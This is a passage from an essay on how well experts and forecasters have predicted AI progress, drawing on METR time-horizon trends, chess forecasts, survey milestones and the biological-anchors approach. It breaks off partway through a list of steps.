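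Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. Mathematicians know exactly what they have to prove, but they seldom predict when somebody will prove it. The conjecture's age suggests only that a proof is not imminent. Muehlhauser writes that in the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that probably all of them would live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof of a third result. Another mathematician proved the third result a few years later. Fermat's last theorem was not proved until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote in 2013.

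If human-level AI needs new insights, forecasting it may be harder still, because nobody can say which ideas are missing or how many. Forecasting would be easier if any one of several ideas were enough, but Armstrong and Sotala held that forecasters need good grounds for assuming this.

They applied the distinction to a common type of forecast, which they called "Moore's law hence AI". The forecaster estimates the computing power of the human brain, extends the hardware trend until computers match it, and predicts human-level AI for that year. This treats AI as pure grind. Suppose computers match the brain in 2035, and AI follows at once if no new idea is needed. Let *p* be the probability that no new idea is needed, and *q* the probability that, if one is needed, somebody finds it by 2035. The probability of human-level AI by 2035 is then *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*. If *p* is 50% and *q* is 20%,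 that probability is 60%, however precisely the forecaster has measured the hardware trend. Neither *p* nor *q* comes from that trend, so the forecast still depends on someone's judgement.

New ideas can also bring forward the arrival of human-level AI by reducing the computing power required. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played chess at the level of the world champion using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. Muehlhauser notes that six years later the program Deep Junior played at that level with a hundredth of the computing power.

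Armstrong and Sotala thought that few forecasts made a convincing case that grind alone would produce human-level AI. One exception was whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a brain and simulate it on a computer. But Muehlhauser pointed out that nobody had yet shown that this method worked even for a simple worm.

### Has progress since 2012 been grind?

The case for grind is much stronger now than when Armstrong and Sotala distinguished it from insight. In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics processors won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Companies have since trained far larger networks with far more data and computing power, and the results have kept improving. This progress also required new ideas, including a new network design in 2017 and, more recently, reinforcement learning that rewards models for correct answers to hard problems. But chip-making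 needed many inventions too, and Moore's law held anyway. If enough people are looking for ideas, they may find them at a fairly steady rate, and a forecaster can treat those ideas as part of the grind.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become. He thinks machines must learn how the physical world works and plan within it, which will require different methods. If he is right, today's trends measure progress towards something short of human-level AI, and we can't extend them to predict when the missing methods will appear.

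Recent tests give his side some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes results that METR published in November 2026. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. However, a weakness in this year's models doesn't show that the methods behind them have a ceiling. Critics would need evidence that performance on such tasks has stopped improving, which a single round of results can't provide.

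In the Anthropic investigation, however, progress sped up without faster growth in computing power. The Indian Express quotes METR as "confident" that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. He also notes that research has roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power holding it back, though one could still come.

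If AI systems can do research, companies can get more research done by buying more computers, which would make more problems solvable by grind. They might even get insights that way. But a forecaster who had extrapolated only computing power would have missed the acceleration. The record since 2012 is therefore good evidence that grind improves abilities that a computer can score, but it doesn't show whether the same methods will produce every ability that human-level AI requires.

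### How regular the trends are

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its staff estimate how long a skilled person needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. They then fit a curve relating a model's success rate to these times, and use it to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, although it may finish them much faster.

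In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Anyone extending the trend must choose where it starts, and the choice makes a large difference to the forecast. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

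The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-tested fewer models, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks thought to take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

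The best models have become too capable for the test to measure reliably. In February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's researchers still see exponential growth in some abilities, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

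Equal multiples on METR's scale may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easy stretch around 2024, so the 89-day figure may overstate the pace of progress. But the easy stretch can't account for all of the speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, reached 320 minutes, which is one doubling roughly every 113 days on the harder part of the scale.

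The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Naam writes that the index has risen steadily for years, and that each doubling of the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time has corresponded to a rise of about five points. If that relationship holds and the horizon doubles every 131 days, the index would rise by about 14 points a year.

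The rate of improvement can change, though. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae, METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The change still surprised specialists. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's widest range for the true figure, 1.3 to 3 times, overlaps Greenblatt's only at 1.3.

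AI progress has nonetheless become more predictable than it was in 2013, when Muehlhauser knew of no long-running trend in software as robust as Moore's law, except possibly in computer chess. Forecasters can now extend several measures a year or so ahead with some confidence about the direction and rough size of the change. Over ten years, however, small differences in the assumed growth rate compound into enormous differences in the forecast. METR found that exponential growth fits its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line does, but growth that will later level off can look exponential at first. METR has seen no sign of levelling off, and it notes that tiny differences in the early data would imply very different ceilings.

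### A trend gives no date without a threshold

Even a perfectly regular trend would not be enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Muehlhauser set two requirements for a useful measure: progress on it must be predictable enough to extrapolate, and reaching a given level must reliably imply that human-level AI has arrived. Researchers have come much closer to meeting the first requirement than the second.

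Computer chess met both requirements for its narrower goal, because programs were improving steadily and everybody agreed that the threshold was beating the world champion. In 1989 the chess master David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when this would happen. Of 43 answers, one named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen were too early, 28 were too late, and one was "never". Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the trend in chess programs' performance and came within about a year, closer than almost all the people building the programs.

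Anyone who forecasts human-level AI from a trend in computing power or time horizons has to choose the level that counts as human-level. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in late 2025 was 5 hours and 20 minutes. The waiting times below are calculated from that figure and METR's fastest and slowest doubling times.

| Horizon chosen as "human-level" | Doublings needed | Wait if it doubles every 89 days | Wait if it doubles every 196 days |
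|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | 4.9 | 1.2 years | 2.6 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | 2.1 years | 4.6 years |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 13.9 | 3.4 years | 7.4 years |

A defender of extrapolation could cite this table in support. The longest threshold is 500 times the shortest, but choosing it instead of the shortest delays the forecast date by only about two years at the fast rate and five at the slow one. If growth stays exponential, the exact threshold hardly matters to someone deciding whether to expect human-level AI in 2030 or 2080.

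That reply assumes that human-level AI lies somewhere on this scale, which METR gives reasons to doubt. METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR therefore says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A tenfold gap means a delay of 3.3 doublings, or 0.8 to 1.8 years at METR's two rates, but only if the shorter horizon grows as fast as the longer one.

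Naam argues that benchmark time horizons overstate the length of the tasks AI can do in real work. He used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and estimated that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. That gap is only about five doublings, but Naam found that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. His results are uncertain because he had to adjust OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or impossible requests, inferred the benchmark horizons instead of measuring them, and tracked growth over only five months. But if he is even roughly right, the horizon on benchmark tasks could reach a working year long before AI can do a year of ordinary research.

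The definition in the 2023 survey of AI researchers makes this problem worse because it covers every possible task, so the date depends on the ability that improves most slowly. Forecasters have their best trends for coding and mathematics, where AI has improved fastest. They have barely begun to measure progress in judgement, such as knowing which research question is worth asking.

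## Feedback: what AI experts can learn from past forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala blamed poor timeline forecasts mainly on missing feedback. Forecasters can learn from an outcome only if it comes while they still remember how they reached their answer and is clear enough that they can't explain a mistake away. They also need many outcomes, because a single success may be luck, and those outcomes have to concern the same kind of question they will face next. Weather forecasters get this kind of feedback. A forecaster who gives tomorrow a 70% chance of rain knows the result within a day and can check hundreds of such forecasts a year.

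Researchers who predict the date of human-level AI get almost no feedback on their forecasts. The little they get comes from predicted dates that have already passed. Someone who predicted in 1980 that human-level AI would arrive by 2000 learned in 2000 that the forecast was wrong, while someone who predicted 2100 has had no feedback yet. A profession that learned only from failed forecasts would keep predicting later dates, even while the technology was getting closer.

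Even the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) may not give forecasters a clear result. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted a question about AGI that someone could settle in 2030, so it asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. For a later survey, it chose a majority vote of its own panel.

Intermediate milestones, such as a benchmark score or a victory at a game, might partly replace the missing feedback, because they come sooner and there are more of them. But forecasters have to word them carefully. The AI researcher Miles Brundage scored his own forecasts for 2017 and found that he had predicted "impressive" progress without saying what would count as impressive. Choosing milestones that bear on the distant event is even harder. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that existential risk is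 a problem for forecasting tournaments because it offers "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The same is true of AI timelines.

### Forty years of forecasts about chess

In computer chess, experts forecast a milestone for decades and then learned the answer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published a prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, as quoted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. They were about 29 years too early. By 1984 experts were much more doubtful. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a computing conference that year could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

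David Levy's 1989 poll on when a computer would beat the world chess champion drew 43 answers, and one was correct. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov eight years later, in 1997. According to Muehlhauser's notes to his MIRI essay, the guesses that were too early ranged from 1992 to 1995 and those that were too late from 1998 to 2056, with eleven people saying 2010 or later. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a thread in a chess newsgroup, discusses the same poll. Whitley, who had the book in which Levy published the answers, put the mean at 2005 and the median at about 2000.

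Muehlhauser called the participants' estimates inaccurately pessimistic, and most of them were. But the median estimate was not bad, since it implied a wait of about eleven years for something that took eight. Someone who asked only one participant might have heard 1994 from Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building the machine that became Deep Blue, or "never" from David Cahlander.

Levy's own forecasts are more informative than the average. In 1986 he plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line, which reached world-champion level in 1994. Three years later, he answered 2014 in his own poll. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, so the graph was three years too early and his guess 17 years too late. Levy had some reason to trust his scepticism, since in 1978 he had won a ten-year-old bet that no computer would beat him at chess. The bet gave him real feedback,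 but only from a single outcome, and it rewarded him for doubting the machines.

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Cray Blitz, had far more feedback than Levy and still revised his date in the wrong direction. He said 2000 in the poll, but by 1993 he thought 2010 to 2020 more likely, because he had spent two years failing to teach his program when an isolated passed pawn is a strength and when it is a liability. He understood this problem very well. He also wrote that Deep Blue might overwhelm its opponents by looking far enough ahead, but he doubted that it would. Hyatt's daily work gave him feedback on his program's mistakes, not on the accuracy of his predictions.

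The success of Levy's graph and Kurzweil's similar extrapolation is evidence that trends predict better than hunches. However, Simon and Newell also appealed to the pace of research. They had no series of ratings to plot in 1958, whereas Levy had 18 years of them. Levy (1997) later compared the experts' guesses with two extrapolations, based on how many positions a program examined per second and on the yearly gain in playing strength.

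Even this milestone was ambiguous. Participants in the newsgroup thread argued over whether "defeat" meant winning one game or a match, and one guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996 and a match in 1997. After the match, Levy ranked Deep Blue among the world's top four players but did not conclude that it was stronger than Kasparov.

### A fifty-year forecast comes due

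In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll on human-level AI itself, answered by computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* dates the poll to 1972 and gives the sample as 67 people in Britain and the United States. Almost all of them expected human-level computing to take more than twenty years, and their answers were split roughly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50.

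Muehlhauser thought this group "did pretty well" because the most common answer was "more than 50 years". He wrote that in 2013, assuming that human-level AI would not arrive within the next ten years, and nobody had built it when the fifty years ended. He also thought the sample was more representative than those of later surveys, whose respondents were mostly people already enthusiastic about the idea. But he conceded that "more than 50 years" covers both several decades and several thousand years, so someone who expected AI in 2030 would have given the same answer as someone who thought it almost impossible.

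*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) reports that the median respondent to a 1972 poll expected human-level AI in 50 years, or 2022. The poll offered only about five options, so some who chose 50 may have had 35 in mind and rounded up. Grace concluded only that AI researchers in the early 1970s were not notably more optimistic than those of her own day. The poll is evidence against the idea that experts have always promised AI in twenty years, but it is much weaker evidence that they are skilled at forecasting it. If human-level AI arrives in 2042, the median date in the latest AI Impacts survey, it will have taken 70 years rather than the 50 that the median respondent predicted.

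The poll gave its participants almost no useful feedback. They would have waited half a century for one result, and those who answered "more than 50 years" would have learned only that they had not yet been proved wrong.

### The milestones of 2016

In 2016, Grace and her colleagues asked machine learning researchers for forecasts that could be checked sooner than those about human-level AI, which they also requested. They asked when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. For each task, researchers gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

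Levermore (2023) checked the answers in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He judged that ten of the 32 milestones had been reached, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated from the experts' median answers that they had expected about nine.

He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and about 0.29 if they had expected two-thirds as long, so their sense of the overall pace was about right.

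The experts were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Levermore tested this by shuffling their forecasts at random among the milestones. This worsened the score to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. But a forecaster who had no idea of the order would give every milestone the same chance, rather than assign confident predictions at random. The experts expected nine successes out of 32, or 28%, and a flat 28% for every milestone would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts' own score.

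In Levermore's table, the median expert gave at least an even chance to eight of the milestones, and four of those had been reached. Of the other 24, six had been reached. The experts may therefore have had some idea of which milestones would come first, but with so few milestones, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five. Levermore also rounded most probabilities down to the nearest figure the experts had stated, which hid some of their skill.

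AI advanced faster than the experts expected at generating text and writing code, and more slowly at games and robotics. They gave AI an even chance of writing good Python code within ten years, and Levermore judged that it did so in under seven. They gave it an even chance of folding laundry within five and a half years, but it had not done so. Their forecasts for the most distant milestones may turn out to be the least accurate. They gave AI only a 10% chance of winning the Putnam mathematics competition for university students within 15 years, and an even chance within 35. Nine years after the survey, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very hard contest for school pupils.

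People can disagree about whether a milestone has been reached. *Atari early*, a post by AI Impacts, treated beating professionals at all Atari games as reached before 2026, the year by which experts had given it a 50% chance. Levermore marked it as not reached. And nobody had asked pundits or professional forecasters the same questions, so we can't tell from the milestones whether AI researchers were better than anyone else.

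### Experts against superforecasters and the public

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made that comparison. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and specialists in various fields answer 172 questions, and it rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four of the AI outcomes.

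| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected too little progress. The experts were closer every time, giving the four results an average probability of 24.6% against the superforecasters' 9.7%. They gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results were far from independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this pushed up all four. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1, but it is safer to treat the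 results as one surprise, which the experts had considered more likely.

The experts' advantage may not have come from knowing about AI. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, and AI happened to change rapidly. On climate technology, the specialists again expected more change than the superforecasters did, but there it made them less accurate. The median expert predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate on the cost of green hydrogen.

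The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. So the claim that experts do no better than laypeople looks wrong for short-range questions.

Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

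The Institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), puts new questions every month to AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. It should eventually provide the repeated scoring that AI forecasting has lacked, but only a few of its questions have informative results so far. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

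GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure about five years early by solving five of the benchmark's hard problems. A reader pointed out in the comments that there were only 15. The previous leading models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts were wrong about the score, but one or two problems more or fewer would have changed it a great deal.

The panel's spring 2026 forecasts for AI software work also soon looked low. The forecasts of the longest task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median of 3 hours, and close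 to what the experts and superforecasters expected nearly eight months later. Some participants may have answered after seeing the new figure, which would make the forecasts look better than they were.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who believed in rapid AI progress came closer in 2025. At the start of the year the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited forecasts on social media and in its newsletter, and received 421 responses. The questions were meant to track roughly the view in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares the median forecasts with the results.

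| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
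| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were not typical AI experts. Of the 73% who had worked on or studied AI, four in five had done so for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The benchmark forecasts were good, but the survey did not include superforecasters or members of the public as separate groups, so we can't tell which group would have done better. Around the time the survey began, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model that scored 24% on FrontierMath. Anyone who answered after that had less progress left to predict than the table suggests.

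The worst miss was on revenue, which the forecasters put at about half its true level even though they were unusually confident in AI. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI calculated that even with the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the growth rates many of them mentioned would have given at most about $19 billion. The forecasters also failed to anticipate how soon OpenAI would judge that its models could help novices create biological or chemical threats. They had much less past data to extrapolate from for AI's real-world effects than for benchmark scores, and timelines for human-level AI depend heavily on those effects.

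### From three years to thirty

None of these results directly tests whether people who forecast well one to three years ahead also forecast well decades ahead. Testing that would require scoring the same people's long-range forecasts, which have not resolved yet. Levermore looked for evidence and found none either way.

Forecasting skill should arguably carry over from one question to another. Levermore quotes a 2021 review in which Dillon notes some evidence that people who forecast well on one topic also do well on others. The habits that help with forecasting next year's benchmark, such as looking up past rates of change and avoiding extreme probabilities without good reason, ought to help with longer forecasts too. But Kahneman and Klein would object that habits can't make up for missing cues. Someone who can read this year's trend may have no information about which obstacles will matter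 in 2045.

The newsgroup thread contains a small example. In 1985 Steven Edwards bet $50 that a chess program would reach senior-master strength, a United States rating of 2400, before the end of 1990. One did so about a year early. He then staked his winnings on a program reaching world-champion level by the end of 1995, and lost because Deep Blue reached it almost a year and a half after that deadline. Edwards was right about the direction both times, and his second date was closer than those of most experts in Levy's poll.

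In the persuasion tournament, good short-range forecasters did not agree about the long range, so they offered no shared view that we could adopt while waiting for confirmation. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Those estimates were of risk by 2100, not dates for human-level AI, but the 2025 survey had a similar result for dates. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well on the year's questions as people who expected them later. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

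Forecasters who agree about the next year can still disagree about the next thirty, because they may disagree about what benchmarks mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that human-level AI is several decades away. The two could expect the same benchmark scores, since Erdil can think that high scores are a poor sign of progress towards human-level AI. If both gave a 60% chance to some score by December and it was reached, our confidence in both would rise equally, and the relative odds of their timelines wouldn't change. Only a question on which they gave different probabilities could change those odds.

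Revenue comes closer to being such a question. Someone who thinks benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness should expect companies to pay less for it than the scores suggest. The three companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, faster than even the optimists had predicted. That is some evidence against the sceptics, but it covers only one year, and companies can earn a great deal from systems that are far from human-level.

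The next group of tournament questions covers a longer period, closing in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. In 2022, experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by then. If he does, the experts will have been much less wrong than the superforecasters, but if he doesn't, the result will hardly separate the two groups, because both thought he probably wouldn't.

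### Have forecasters corrected their mistakes?

Superforecasters seem to have learned from underestimating AI. In 2022 they were far more doubtful than experts about AI progress. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel predicted a date for the eight-hour software milestone that was two years earlier than the experts' date. The panel also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, rated on a ten-level scale where electricity ranks at 8. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's average barely changed. The group that had underestimated AI most in the tournament made the larger correction, although the panel's superforecasters may not be the same people who took part in the tournament.

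The experts' record is less encouraging. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Two months later, its new panel made the low programming forecast that GPT-5.2 soon exceeded, and the 2026 forecasts of task length were nearly met within weeks. Todd compared forecasts over 18 months of AI progress and found errors in the same direction. Forecasters who repeatedly underestimate progress should raise their next forecasts, but many raised theirs too little or not at all.

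Raising every forecast would also have been a mistake. The 2025 respondents forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they had noticed how quickly other benchmarks reached their ceilings. Chess experts overcorrected for earlier optimism. Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but experts later doubted that this would ever happen, and then most of them guessed too late a date.

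Most AI researchers who answer surveys have had little chance to learn even this much. Unlike weather forecasters, who see their own scores, they may never hear how their answers turned out. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes one of the few follow-ups, a survey in late 2019 that recontacted respondents from 2016. By then, only one of the 32 milestones, winning the World Series of Poker, had reached the date by which it was forecast to have an even chance of being achieved.

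## Breaking the question into parts: explicit models and gut judgement

AI researchers have had almost no chance to learn from experience when human-level AI will arrive, but perhaps they can work it out by reasoning. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an answer that comes to mind by recognition are valid cues and practice with feedback. An engineer who calculates whether a new bridge will carry a train doesn't need to have seen similar bridges fail. She writes down the loads and the strength of the steel, and a colleague can check each line. If a timeline forecast were an argument of this kind, we could judge it by its steps and worry less about the forecaster's record.

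Even people who know how to do a calculation can go wrong when they rely on intuition instead. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1969 study in which Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked statisticians and research methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes for experiments. The participants relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew the relevant rules. Tversky and Kahneman advised researchers to compute sample sizes instead.

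### The steps nobody can calculate

Every explicit forecast of human-level AI so far has included at least one step that nobody can calculate. A bridge engineer can look up the strength of steel because other people have tested it, but nobody has measured how much computing power human-level AI needs, or whether computing power alone would be enough. Muehlhauser's MIRI essay gives the example of Vernor Vinge, who based the AI predictions in his 1993 article on hardware trends. When Vinge reprinted the article ten years later, he added that we might get sufficient hardware and still not have solved the software problem.

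Armstrong and colleagues found such gaps in many predictions by AI experts, who filled them with judgement. Armstrong and colleagues thought these predictions could still have value, since judgement formed over years of related work may be the best tool available. But they wanted forecasters to state the hidden assumptions. Two experts who disagree about a date can then find the assumption they disagree about, and an outsider can ask whether either expert knows much about that narrower question.

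Armstrong and colleagues examined a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who treated the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions and used their timing to predict when the next one would come and how fast it would be. They asked whether the pattern would have survived small changes to history. A different climate could have confined early humans to a few regions and changed the date of farming. The ancient Greeks might have begun an industrial revolution, or Europe might have lacked coal and begun one much later. If the dates depended on such accidents, they are poor evidence of a rule. This criticism was possible only because Hanson had given his reasoning as well as his conclusion.

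Stating a model's assumptions usually widens the range of a forecast, because the model does not cover futures in which those assumptions are false. Forecasters can also vary the model's inputs and see how much the forecast changes. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that this tests the model's robustness more than its accuracy.

### Why formulas beat the people they copy

A forecaster might hope that a model built partly from guesses would still beat the guesses alone, and Goldberg's study of clinicians seems to support this. He used regression to estimate how much weight each clinician gave to each of a personality test's 11 scales. The resulting models diagnosed new patients better than the clinicians did.

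The models did better because they were consistent. A clinician who sees the same profile twice may give two different diagnoses, perhaps because she is tired or influenced by the previous patient. Suppose her weighted judgement has a correlation of 0.40 with the truth, and random noise doubles the variance of her answers. Her actual answers then have a correlation with the truth of 0.40 divided by the square root of 2, or 0.28. A formula that copies her weights without the noise restores the correlation to 0.40 using only the information she already had. It also leaves out any real insight that her weights don't capture, but for Goldberg's clinicians this was evidently worth less than the consistency.

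*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, by William Grove and colleagues (2000), reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than human judges. The formulas' advantage held across different kinds of task and for judges with different amounts of experience.

These results don't carry over directly to AI timelines, because the researchers could check both the formulas and the people against known outcomes. A forecaster has no past arrivals of human-level AI to fit a formula to or test it on.

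Goldberg's method partly avoids this problem. He took the weights from the clinicians' own answers and needed the patients' diagnoses only to test the formula. In principle, a psychologist could show an AI researcher a hundred imaginary states of the field, ask for a date in each case, and build a formula from the answers. The formula would remove the researcher's inconsistency. But if she gave too much weight to computing power in every case, the formula would too, and there would be no outcome to reveal the mistake. Goldberg's result therefore gives some reason to expect models to make timeline forecasts more consistent, but much less reason to expect them to correct an error that forecasters share.

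Inconsistency is a problem in AI timeline forecasting, even among careful forecasters. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster placed their views between those of two others, then rechecked their own numbers and found this was wrong. The forecaster admitted that these views "aren't that stable on reflection".

### The Uncertain Future and biological anchors

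According to Shanteau, experts tend to do better on problems that can be split into parts. Muehlhauser recommended splitting up the question of when human-level AI will arrive, citing the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's advice to solve the simpler problems separately and join the answers with "a logical glue". Forecasters can do this, but it helps only if they know more about the parts than about the whole. If they multiply three quantities that are each uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 50, assuming the errors are independent.

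The Uncertain Future, a website from when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, was an early attempt to break the question into parts. Visitors entered probabilities for questions such as how much computing power AI would need and how long hardware would keep improving, and the website combined their answers into a distribution over dates. Muehlhauser called it "a simple toy model". Visitors could base their hardware estimates on past trends, but had to guess at the computing power needed. The website was useful for ensuring that each visitor's forecast followed from their beliefs, but it couldn't make those beliefs more accurate.

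Ajeya Cotra tried to replace the guess about computing power with evidence from biology. Her 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, concerned transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She reasoned in four steps:

1. **Estimate the brain's computing power.** Her central figure was about 10^15 operations a second, with a range of several orders of magnitude around it (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).
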